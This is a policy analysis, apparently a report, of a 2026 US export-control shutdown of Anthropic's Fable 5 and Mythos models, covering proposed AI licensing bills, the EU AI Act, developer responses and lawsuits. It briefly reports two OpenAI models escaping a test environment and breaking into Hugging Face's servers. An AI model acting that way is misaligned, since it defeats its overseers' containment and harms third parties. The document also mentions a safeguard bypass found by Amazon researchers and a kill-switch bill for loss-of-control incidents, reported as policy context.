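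Unpredictable decisions also harm customers. De Mooy mentions universities, health systems and banks, which learned in June that the government could cut off an important supplier without warning. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, told Axios (*Trump's shadow AI policy*, 2026) that the government's willingness to remove the best models so abruptly from all foreign use showed that decision makers no longer cared about the strategy behind its own programme for exporting American AI. A statutory emergency order would interrupt service just as abruptly, but published criteria would help a hospital judge how likely that was and decide whether to pay for a second supplier.

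It also matters who decides, and the government has lost many of the people who would decide well. The Brennan Center reports that CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, has lost a third of its staff and nearly all of its senior career officials. The NSA largely escaped the cuts, although a political purge removed some of its leaders. Axios reported in June that Treasury Secretary Bessent and National Cyber Director Cairncross were clashing over AI. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross wasn't acting urgently enough. The White House said the two men were working closely together.

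If officials make a mistake, outsiders can't easily correct it. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, opposes an FDA for AI but considers the current arrangement worse. An agency set up by Congress would have to decide on technical grounds, publish its reasoning and hear appeals. Now, no one knows what made Fable 5 too dangerous for the market or safe enough to return.

Private talks got Fable 5 back on the market after 19 days, probably faster than an ordinary lawsuit would have, which could be an argument for executive discretion. But its developer could fly researchers to Washington and reach the Commerce Secretary by phone. A small developer without that access might wait much longer.

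Londoño goes too far in treating Anthropic's case as a warning to companies that refuse testing, because Anthropic says it cooperated with government testers before the launch.

Critics on the left and right agree on most of this but want different remedies. The Center for American Progress wants a broad system of rules and safeguards for frontier models. Londoño wants a statute that covers only significant risks and limits what regulators can do.

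### The testing centre's independence

CAISI is the obvious source of technical advice that doesn't depend on politics. But it has stopped publishing its assessments, so the public has only Anthropic's statement as evidence that CAISI thought well of Fable 5's original safeguards.

The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, according to an Associated Press story carried in Spanish by América TeVé. It hired a director in April and dismissed them within days. The replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISI's parent institute now runs the centre as well. In August, members of Congress began asking why the public reports had stopped.

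Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring CAISI more influence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, but a better-funded centre would be of limited use to outsiders if they could not read or trust its results.

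A draft bill from June would have given CAISI a statutory basis and authorised $100 million a year for it, according to the *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026). The Commerce Secretary, who also signs letters like the one to Anthropic, would still have appointed the centre's director, so the bill would have increased its capacity more than its independence.

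The tester's capacity matters a great deal when a review has a deadline. Under a plan from OpenAI, CAISI would have to test frontier models before launch but could not block them, and a developer could launch if the tests were late. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that such a requirement is only as strong as CAISI's staffing. De Mooy's proposal to let developers launch when time runs out has the same weakness. It protects companies from endless delay, but an understaffed tester would let models through unexamined unless officials were ready to use another power.

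### What a court might require of a gate

Mark and Scher derive a similar list of safeguards from constitutional law. If courts treat an AI model or its output as protected speech, a licensing system would restrain speech before it happens. The government would generally need to set clear standards for approving or refusing a licence, decide promptly and give applicants access to a court, and it would have to justify any refusal. A court might not impose these requirements if it found that the system regulated a model's dangerous abilities without regard to its message.

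Mark and Scher also argue that the power must come from Congress. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide a matter of great economic or political importance. They conclude that no agency has such authority over frontier models in general. They wrote nine months before the June 12 directive and looked mainly at the Defense Production Act, a law on military supplies that Biden had used for his AI order. Their conclusion casts doubt on Commerce's claim under export law but does not settle it.

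### The European Union's powers

The EU's AI Act is a working example of oversight under rules set by law. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. A provider doesn't need permission to launch. If the computation used to train a model passes the public threshold of 10²⁵ operations, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, though it may argue that the model poses no systemic risk.

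The Commission can demand documents and, if these are not enough, test the model itself. It has to state its legal basis and its reasons when it asks for access. If the tests raise serious concerns, it can tell the provider to reduce the risk and, where necessary, to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can fine a provider that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider has a right to be heard before the Commission fines it and can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

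The Commission would have good answers to most of De Mooy's questions, but the Act sets no maximum length for a restriction. The Act also leaves much to judgement. "Systemic risk" includes foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and the Commission can classify a model as posing systemic risk even if it is below the computation threshold.

### Four bills in Congress

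None of the main US bills is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The fourth, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give the decision to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who would consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence.

| Bill | What lets officials act | Who decides |
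|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | A finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce Secretary |
| MONITOR Act | Any planned launch of an advanced model, which needs approval first | New regulator in the Commerce Department |
| SAFE AI Act | A model that seems unacceptably dangerous | Commerce Secretary |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A catastrophic incident, such as loss of control | Secretary of Homeland Security |

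The July version of the FRONTIER Act most directly addresses the criticisms of the June directive. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026), the act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a listed kind, such as one in which the model gave help with a cyber weapon that was not otherwise publicly available.

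The Commerce Secretary could issue a provisional order at once if the danger left no time for notice. It would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. Every order would have to state its basis and what the developer must do to have it lifted. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to federal court. Congress would receive a copy of each order. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful ones would be crimes.

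If this bill had been law on 12 June, Lutnick could still have acted that afternoon. But he would have had to show evidence that the help Fable 5 gave was not available elsewhere, or that the model posed some other catastrophic risk. Anthropic's main argument, that other public models could find the same flaws, would have directly addressed the legal test of whether the help was available elsewhere.

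Trahan has since revised the bill. Hashim and colleagues describe the new version as the least prescriptive of the three Commerce bills, with no binding federal safety standards. Unlike the July version, it would not override stronger state laws.

The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would require developers to get approval before every launch of an advanced model, which makes it a licensing law in the strict sense. Like the FRONTIER Act, it relies on independent organisations to check the models. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

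The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would instead place government evaluators inside companies to test models even before internal use. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the bill would include due process for developers, civil penalties and an emergency power for "serious and immediate danger". The emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most of the rest would take 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider the bill's biggest problem. This delay lends some support to the argument that formal rules arrive too late, although Congress could shorten it.

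The AI Kill Switch Act would require the largest developers to keep the technical ability to slow down or shut off their models. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* gives the thresholds as $500 million in yearly revenue from a model whose training used more than $100 million of computing power. Defying an emergency shutdown order could cost a developer $20 million a day, twice the maximum in the July FRONTIER Act. Officials would have to match their response to the severity of the incident, starting with a slowdown.

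*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill partly as a remedy for what happened in June, when Commerce had to "awkwardly use an export law" to shut down Anthropic's models. The bill might not have helped then, because it would let the government give orders after a covered incident, such as a loss of control (TechRepublic, *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*, 2026). Amazon's researchers had reported a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards, but nobody has shown that it led to a catastrophe.

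### Discretion inside a statute

Putting a power in a statute does not by itself limit discretion. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic cited a statute and a published regulation, but he didn't have to justify his finding of an unacceptable risk.

Some of the new bills contain similarly open wording. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer's precautions are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. One assessor might count faster medical research as a benefit and approve a model that another would reject. Independent organisations apply this standard when they assess the largest developers, while the Secretary's emergency power requires imminent risk, a narrower test.

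The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI require companies to set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep specified levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues believe that CAISI could use this power to ban fully automated AI research. That would be a far greater power than Lutnick used in June, and CAISI, which would hold it, currently has no permanent director.

Congress would also have to address the powers officials already hold, or officials could use them to avoid the new procedure. The July FRONTIER Act tries to do this by making its emergency orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. But in June Lutnick cited a different danger, that foreign military intelligence would get the models. A future Secretary could cite the same danger and argue that the restriction falls outside the Act.

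## Whether developers changed their behaviour

Licensing doesn't change developers' behaviour if they would have acted the same way without it. This is hard to tell for 2026, because the leading companies were becoming more careful with their most capable models while the government was pressuring them.

### Four kinds of change

The easiest change to recognise is compliance with an order. The developer stops doing something when the order takes effect and starts again when it ends.

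A developer complies in advance when it does what officials want, or what it expects them to want, before anyone orders it to. Proving this requires some record of what the developer had planned. If a company planned to release a model to everyone, officials asked it to wait, and it waited, the request probably caused the delay. Without a record of the plan, an outsider can't tell whether the company was complying with officials or being cautious for its own reasons.

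A change to safeguards or launch practice is lasting only if it continues after the pressure that produced it ends. A company that adds a filter to satisfy officials and loosens it two months later has made a concession, whereas one that builds the same filter into its next model without being asked has changed its practice. Even then, its customers, its own rules or a recent accident might explain the change just as well as official pressure.

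Strategic responses are attempts to change the licensing requirement or get around it, through lobbying, redesigning the product or moving abroad. They count only if the developer began them, or put much more into them, after the requirement appeared. This is hard to establish for lobbying, because these companies had already been asking for various kinds of AI regulation for years.

### What developers did before the gate

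In April 2026, about two months before the executive order, Anthropic decided not to put its Mythos Preview model on general sale. It cited the model's "large increase in capabilities" and offered it to selected organisations for defensive work. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that the company published a 244-page account of the model's abilities, the first time it had done so for a model it was not selling, and announced no plans for a commercial launch. So a developer was giving trusted partners early access before the president made it government policy.

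April is a better baseline than May, although the government reportedly approved Anthropic's list of partners even then. By mid-May, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026), the industry was anxiously waiting for new White House guidance, so a company that became more careful that month may have been preparing for rules it expected.

Anthropic's own policy had also been changing, though not always towards caution. In February it dropped a commitment to pause training if a model's abilities outpaced the company's control over them, arguing that a pause by one developer could leave the world less safe if others carried on (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)). In the month before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on cyber safeguards. On launch day its head of product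 management, Dianne Penn, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" and expected to block some legitimate work (Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026)). The June 12 directive came three days after the launch, so it can't have caused any of these changes.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Developer's earlier plan | Government's act | What the developer did | Rival explanation |
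|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | No general sale | Reportedly approved the partner list | Gave it to selected organisations | Anthropic's own view of the danger |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | Keep Fable 5 on sale worldwide | Licence requirement | Shut both down for everyone | None for the timing |
| Fable 5's safeguards, late June | Reduce false alarms | Talks on ending the licence requirement | Added a filter that also blocked more harmless requests | Anthropic might have fixed the flaw anyway |
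| GPT-5.6, June and July | Open launch in late June | Request to start with a few partners | Held a 13-day preview | OpenAI's own caution about hacking |
| GPT-6 Astra, August and September | Summer launch, according to rumour | Voluntary review | Delayed it, then limited its strongest hacking abilities | OpenAI's own rules and a security incident |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, September | Fewer false alarms, more Mythos partners | Talks on who may use Mythos | Loosened Fable's filters, kept Mythos to US organisations | Customers' complaints and a planned share sale, for Fable |
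| Gemini 4 Argon, 30 September | Unknown | Voluntary accord signed the day before | Offered it to the government first and the public later | Google's own caution and Anthropic's example |
| Cryptography findings, December | Unknown | NSA reportedly asked for a pause or tighter control | Told the government first, withheld the methods | Normal handling of dangerous flaws |

### The order and the request in June

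Anthropic obeyed an order on 12 June. It acted on the letter rather than the earlier phone calls, and it restored Fable 5 the day after the restriction ended. No other event that week would explain the timing.

GPT-5.6 is the best evidence of compliance in advance, because Altman described both the original plan and why it changed in his "bad news" post. The Center for American Progress takes the episode as proof that shutting down Anthropic's models was having its "intended effect" on other developers. The request clearly had an effect, but OpenAI had held earlier talks with officials, so it is uncertain how much of that effect came from fear after the shutdown.

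The request had much less influence on the model's safeguards. By the preview, OpenAI had already spent weeks trying to break its own safeguards. The automated part of that testing alone used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip. Officials may have asked for some of the "many changes" Altman later mentioned, but nobody has said what those changes were.

Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, thought the effect in June was much broader. He said that the government had caused "an almost complete moratorium on new releases", according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). At the time, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could offer the public its best model, but by 9 July both could. Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro, which was expected in June, was also late, but Outlook Business reports that Google held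 it back to improve its coding, so the government was not to blame for that delay.

### What lasted at Anthropic

Commerce Secretary Lutnick took some credit for changing the product. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. The only technical change Anthropic has described is the new classifier, a filter that blocks the technique described in Amazon's report.

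Anthropic would probably have responded to that technique anyway, because it routinely updates its filters when people find ways past them. But it maintained that the technique had produced only harmless defensive work, and it knew that the new filter would interrupt ordinary programming more often. If it believed this, it would have had little reason to inconvenience its customers so quickly unless it had an official to satisfy. The directive therefore probably caused the change, or at least its speed and severity.

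Anthropic soon eased the stricter filtering. On 1 September it launched Fable 5.1, which it said would interrupt medical and biological questions 85% less often and, for some users, cybersecurity work about 60% less often per session (Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026)). This was roughly what the company had intended before the directive. When it launched Fable 5, it said that the filters acted in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and that it wanted to reduce false alarms as quickly as it could.

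The published percentages don't show whether interruptions fell because protection weakened or because the filter became better at letting harmless requests through while still stopping dangerous ones. They do suggest that the government's intervention didn't leave Anthropic permanently more restrictive towards the public.

Anthropic's procedures for handling jailbreaks may have changed for longer. When the directive ended, the company announced a round-the-clock team to watch for reports of jailbreaks, a programme for outside researchers to submit them, and the shared severity scale it was drafting with other companies. It said that the events of June had shown the need for such a scale. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), by September OpenAI was also working with industry partners on a common rating system and had its own round-the-clock response programme. If the companies adopt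 one scale and keep using it, the dispute will be part of the reason. But OpenAI already had a process for fixing newly found jailbreaks in June, so the idea did not come entirely from the government.

The strongest evidence of a lasting effect is that in September, two months after Commerce withdrew the licence requirement, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations. Anthropic had previously given Mythos Preview to partners in several countries, and on 9 June it said it would "soon" open Mythos 5 to more organisations through a broader programme. tbreak, a technology site in the United Arab Emirates, reports that in September Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government on adding other partners at home and abroad.

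Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the new versions keeps the June arrangement of one model with two levels of safeguards. That split began before the directive, so it is not a response to the government. On the public evidence, though, Anthropic does restrict the nationality of Mythos' users because of the government, and now does so at launch without waiting for an order. It could have had its own security reasons for a short list, since each version is more capable than the last. But it had planned to lengthen the list, foreign partners are customers too, and the company says it is working out wider access with officials.

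### The autumn launches

OpenAI's next major model, Astra, also came out late, in stages, and after officials had seen it, but the dates suggest that this was due to the company's own rules rather than the government's review. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking abilities. It slowed the model's development, as required by its Preparedness Framework, a set of internal rules first published in 2023. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of the delay. The company had already decided on this restriction when it told officials, unlike the one in June, which they had requested.

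In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had got out of a closed test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company, according to 24ur's *Prepameten model umetne inteligence*. OpenAI stopped some of its frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks. It held back larger training runs for longer while it improved security, and restarted the biggest of them on 28 August. Astra was not involved in the break-in, but most companies would have slowed down after such an incident without being told to.

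A review delays a launch only if officials finish it after the developer is ready to launch by its own standards, and the delay is the time between those two dates. The review of GPT-5.6 added about 13 days. The review of Astra seems to have added two days at most. OpenAI declared Astra's safeguards good enough for launch on 1 September, Altman spoke of the review in the past tense on 2 September, and the model launched on 3 September.

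This holds only if OpenAI did not stretch its own preparations to fit the review, which outsiders can't check. It also doesn't show whether officials changed the model. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes the strict controls on internal use of Astra to the Preparedness Framework and the Hugging Face incident. Asked about the voluntary review, Altman told Axios, "But we of course did it." He could have said that whether OpenAI took part willingly or felt it had no choice.

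Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) offers another explanation for both companies' conduct that week. Each was preparing to sell shares to the public and had to convince investors that it was growing and governments that it was careful. OpenAI warned users that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, while Anthropic advertised that its own would do so less. Both companies faced the same government review but moved in opposite directions, so the review can't have been what mainly determined how strict their filters were.

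Google followed on 30 September, saying it would keep its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being (AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026)). It would voluntarily give the US government access first and collect testers' feedback before a wider launch. Google's chief AI architect, Koray Kavukcuoglu, wrote that models with this level of ability should be rolled out gradually.

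Google's chief executive had signed the White House accord only the day before, and companies don't normally plan a launch overnight. The accord also covers internal controls and audits, not who gets a model first. Google may have settled the order of access in earlier talks with officials. It had agreed to government testing in May, Tom's Hardware reported, so giving the government early access was not new to it. It could also have been following Anthropic, which had restricted Mythos Preview in much the same way five months earlier.

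By October, all three leading American developers had held back a top model, or its strongest abilities, from the general public. The first had done so before there was an executive order or a directive. The government can claim much more credit for being among the first to get access than for the developers' decision to give some users access before others.

The accord itself could still change how these companies work. Besides the safety teams and auditors, developers promised an independent board committee to oversee the teams, according to the Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. Because they made the promises in public, the Federal Trade Commission might be able to act against a company that broke them. It is too early to know whether companies will create something new or just give existing staff new titles.

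### The cryptography findings

On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the findings promptly to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, and are adding safeguards so that their models don't help anyone develop new attacks of this kind.

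The companies had good reason to go to the US government first, whether or not they feared another letter from Commerce. Security researchers who discover a dangerous flaw commonly warn the people who can fix it before they tell the public, and the government sets many cryptographic standards and runs many systems that depend on them. This may explain what looks like a big change from April, when Anthropic made its own decision about Mythos Preview and published hundreds of pages about it.

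Anthropic and OpenAI's response to a reported NSA request is more revealing, though reports differ on what the agency wanted. AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites The New York Times as saying the NSA asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. Head Topics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, which summarises a report based on the Financial Times, says the agency wanted to limit such work to small, tightly defined teams that coordinated closely with it.

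The companies appear to be continuing their tests. Their statement cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from finding the same things. If the NSA asked for a complete stop, the two developers have refused at least part of its request, with no known penalty so far. They may be complying if it asked only for small teams. The request also concerned research, and a company might well refuse to stop research but still wait for approval before a launch.

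### Lobbying, redesign and relocation

Both companies used the events of June to ask for a more regular review that would apply to every developer. Anthropic wrote that the rules should be "codified in strong regulation and applied equally across frontier model developers". OpenAI had asked for a repeatable process a few days earlier. Anthropic had an obvious reason to want equal treatment, because its competitors had kept selling their models while its own were unavailable.

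Both companies supported regulation before the directive. Altman first testified to Congress in 2023 and told Axios he had expected Congress to establish a "basic framework" then, and Amodei published his essay on blocking dangerous models days before the directive. The directive seems to have made their requests more specific about procedure and more urgent. The suspicion that large laboratories want rules to keep out smaller competitors applies as much to their requests after June as to those before.

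Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body led by the United States. According to Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI*, developers would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before launch, and submission could later become compulsory. The body would update its tests every quarter and cover open and closed models from any country, but not non-frontier models from start-ups and universities. The proposal keeps the executive order's 30 days but drops the framework's exemption for open-weight models, some of which compete with Google's models.

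The threat of more restrictions may also have kept some companies quiet. According to PYMNTS, industry representatives told Politico in June that they were wary of pressing the White House for answers in case they ended up under export controls themselves. One policy adviser who works with the major laboratories said it felt as if they were "walking on eggshells". Researchers who count public statements and lobbying meetings could easily miss this silence.

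Anthropic's clearest change was to how it handles customers' identities. Mondaq, which publishes law firms' commentary, presumes that Anthropic extended its privacy policy to citizenship data to comply with the directive, and it is hard to think of another reason for a chatbot company to want that information. If Anthropic builds a working citizenship check, it could obey a similar order without cutting off Americans. But that could also make such an order easier for officials to issue, since most of the people it hurt would live abroad.

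There is no public sign that any of these developers has moved abroad to avoid licensing. Moving would do little to avoid it, because US export rules apply to items of American origin wherever they go.

### Customers and foreign governments

Customers noticed the loss of Anthropic's models immediately. *Why the US Restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable* (McCann, 2026) quotes Robert Davitt of the software company Fin, who felt "quasi-lobotomized" on the first working day without them. The legal technology company Legion went to court because its teams in Canada had lost access. Multinational companies had to consider whether staff in the United States could share the tools with foreign colleagues.

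A sensible customer might respond by paying for a second supplier, and a little evidence suggests that some want to. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes customers' requests among AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to depend less on Claude. He gave the frequent interruptions from its safeguards as part of the reason. Anthropic had chosen strict filters before the directive and made them stricter because of it, so the government is responsible for only some of the customers' discontent.

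In May, European governments were seeking access to models like Mythos for their own security testing. After the shutdown, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, warned against relying too heavily on a small number of powerful AI tools, and the European Commission also raised concerns. Savinder Puri, an executive at the IT company Zensar Technologies, asked whether India's large IT services industry, which had built much of its work on American AI, should take the shutdown as a warning.

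Puri and Carney spoke within three days of the shutdown, and neither announced a purchase. A government that took the warning seriously would put money into domestic models or sign a contract with a supplier outside the United States. Even then, researchers would need to know whether the government had already planned to do so, since governments had reasons to want their own AI industries long before June.

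Comparing Claude's weekly share of requests at companies like Perla's before 12 June, during the shutdown and after 1 July could show whether customers left and whether they came back. The comparison would need careful interpretation, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days before the shutdown, so few customers can have come to depend on it, and Anthropic's older models kept working throughout. Many subscribers were also getting Fable 5 at no extra cost for an introductory period. GPT-5.6 became available to everyone on 9 July and would have attracted some customers even without the shutdown.

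Stock prices also offer little evidence of whether developers changed their behaviour. Anthropic was still privately held in June, although it was aiming for a listing at more than $1 trillion. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost nearly 3% of its market value after news that Gemini 3.5 Pro was late. That drop gives some idea of how much investors think a delay costs, and of why a developer might accept many conditions to avoid one.

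### What so few cases can show

A few launches can't establish an average effect. Suppose developers launch six models in a season, officials ask for a delay to one of them, and that model has the longest wait. Even if the request made no difference, there was a one in six chance that this model would have the longest wait. Researchers usually want that chance to be one in twenty or lower before they rule out coincidence, which would take at least twenty launches if only one model were reviewed. At the spring 2026 pace of about two launches a month, that would take ten months, and by then the models, the reviewers and the rules would all have changed.

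One well-documented case can still show that an effect exists. The reason Fable 5 went offline is clear without statistics, and Altman's account of the launch he had planned is good evidence about GPT-5.6. But companies choose which plans to reveal. A developer annoyed by a delay has a reason to mention the launch it had wanted, while developers have a reason to keep quiet about features they dropped to please officials or models they decided not to build.

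Finding developers to compare them with is also difficult. The framework may not apply to Meta or a maker of open-weight models, but they read the same news about Anthropic. If they also became more careful, comparing against them would understate the gate's effect. A simple comparison of reviewed and unreviewed models would overstate it, because officials review the most capable models, which careful developers would hold back longer anyway.

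### A better study

Researchers could learn much more if they started collecting evidence before the next review. Each developer would give an independent body, such as the Government Accountability Office, a sealed plan stating when it intended to launch a model, who would get access, and what safeguards it would use. The government would provide the dates of its requests and the model's score on the classified benchmark. After the launch, researchers with security clearances would open the plan and compare it with what the developer did.

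Researchers could compare models that scored just above the threshold for review with models that scored just below it. These models should be about equally dangerous, so their developers would have similar reasons to be careful, apart from the review. Suppose that before the framework existed, models in both groups usually launched 10 days after they were finished. If that wait rose to 30 days just above the threshold and 18 days just below it, the 8-day rise below the threshold would presumably reflect causes common to all developers, such as longer safety testing. The review would account for the other 12 days of the 20-day rise above it.

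Besides delays, the researchers should record changes to safeguards and to the list of countries served, because the longest-lasting change at Anthropic has been in who may use Mythos. They should also include models that never launched, which do not appear in public announcements.

Few models would fall close to the threshold in any one year, so the study would have to run for several years. A company could also file an unrealistically early launch date in order to blame the government for its own delays, so researchers would have to check the planned date against engineering records and what the company had told its customers.

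## How the gate is challenged

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI went to court over what the government asked of it in June. The lawsuit against the June 12 directive came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, and ended without a ruling. Anyone who sues over an export control faces several obstacles, some of which Congress created deliberately.

### Who may sue

A plaintiff in federal court needs standing, which means showing a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling could remedy. Anthropic would have had no trouble showing this, because Commerce addressed the letter to it and the letter took its products off the market. A citizen whose only complaint is that the government shouldn't have this power does not have standing.

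Customers fall somewhere in between. Legion, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, depends on Anthropic's models. Its American staff lost Fable 5 because Anthropic shut the model down for everyone, and the government could have blamed Anthropic for that. But some of Legion's developers are Canadians working in Canada, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), and the directive itself cut them off. Legion also claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), so it could argue that it had lost something it was entitled to.

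Britain's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models when it lost access, would have had a weaker case, because the US Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights.

The voluntary review is even harder to challenge. When the government acts by request, the company with the strongest case may be the least willing to sue. OpenAI consented to the delay of GPT-5.6, and its customers would face the standing problem that defeated the plaintiffs in *Murthy v. Missouri*.

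### The exemption from ordinary review

Most lawsuits against federal agencies rely on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946. It requires agencies to consult the public before issuing most rules and lets courts set aside decisions that are unlawful or badly reasoned.

Congress exempted Commerce's export controls from nearly all of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). Section 4821(a) of Title 50, printed in the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024), exempts Commerce's work under the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) from sections 551, 553 to 559 and 701 to 706 of Title 5. Section 553 requires agencies to consult the public, and sections 701 to 706 let people take an agency to court. According to a National Academies study, the Export Administration Act of 1979 already shielded Commerce from judicial review under the APA, and it was the only major export statute to do so.

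Penalties are an exception, because Commerce must offer a hearing before it fines a company. A developer that defied a letter would therefore get a hearing that a compliant developer would not, though it would also risk prosecution.

Without the APA, a plaintiff can still argue that an agency acted *ultra vires*, meaning beyond the powers Congress gave it. This is much harder than showing that the agency misread the law. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court limited such claims to cases where an agency goes entirely beyond its powers and violates a specific prohibition in a statute.

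The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard a claim of this kind in *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022). Commerce had concluded that Changji, a Chinese textile company, used forced labour, and had put it on the Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. Changji disputed the finding and argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under ECRA and broken its own regulations. The trial judge thought the claim was likely to fail and refused an injunction, and the appeals court agreed, according to MLex's *US appeals court rejects injunction in Changji Esquel Textile case* (2022).

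The best-known objections to the June 12 directive would have been hard to sustain under this test. Commerce may have been wrong to treat access to a hosted model as an export, and it apparently never put frontier models through the identification process that section 4817 describes. But the statute tells Commerce how to identify a technology and does not expressly bar it from controlling anything else in the meantime, so a judge could think the directive was probably unlawful and still let it stand.

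Legion's argument about informational materials fits the test better because it rests on an express prohibition in ECRA. Legion would still have had to persuade the court that a model or its answers count as informational materials.

The Supreme Court's ruling in *Loper Bright* (2024) may not make export controls easier to challenge. It told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous statutes. That should make BIS vulnerable because, as Moloney (2025) points out in *BIS Meets Loper Bright*, the agency relies heavily on broad terms such as "national security", whose scope it has kept expanding without clear justification. But the Court based its ruling on section 706 of the APA, which does not apply to ECRA, so a lower court might decide that the old deference survives for export controls.

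### Constitutional claims and deference

Despite the exemption from the APA, a company can still sue under the Constitution for a violation of free speech or due process. Changji's suit included a due process claim.

A developer can make two kinds of free speech claim. It might argue that its model or the model's output is speech, which would raise questions like those in the 1990s encryption cases. Or it might argue that officials punished it for criticising them. The second claim works even if a model is only a product, because the protected speech is what the company's executives said in public.

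Due process generally requires the government to give notice and a chance to respond before it takes away a protected interest. In an emergency, officials may act first and hear the company afterwards. Anthropic could have argued that it was denied due process, because it heard about the danger by phone on the day of the shutdown, without written evidence. The government would have answered that a hole in the safeguards of a powerful hacking tool was an emergency.

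Judges would probably have given that answer weight, because they tend to defer to the executive on national security. Deference matters most for questions of fact. If the NSA told a judge that the bypass of Fable 5's safeguards was dangerous, the judge would be reluctant to rely on Anthropic's own tests instead, even if they were good. Courts have more room to disagree with the executive about what a statute means or whether officials acted out of spite.

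### Legion's case and the problem of timing

Legion sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June, alleging that the directive exceeded the government's authority under ECRA and IEEPA and violated the APA. It asked the court to set the directive aside and said it would seek a preliminary injunction, which would suspend the directive while the case continued. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" because it could not later regain ground lost to competitors during a shutdown. The APA claim would probably have failed because of section 4821.

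Commerce exempted a list of American organisations three days after Legion sued, and withdrew the directive four days later. The suit may have added some pressure, but Anthropic and Commerce had been negotiating since 13 June, and nobody involved has credited Legion with the result.

Legion had dropped the suit by the end of July. It had its models back, and federal courts can't rule on a dispute that is over, or "moot". According to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had been about "whether a federal agency can shut off commercial AI infrastructure without warning". No court has ruled on that question.

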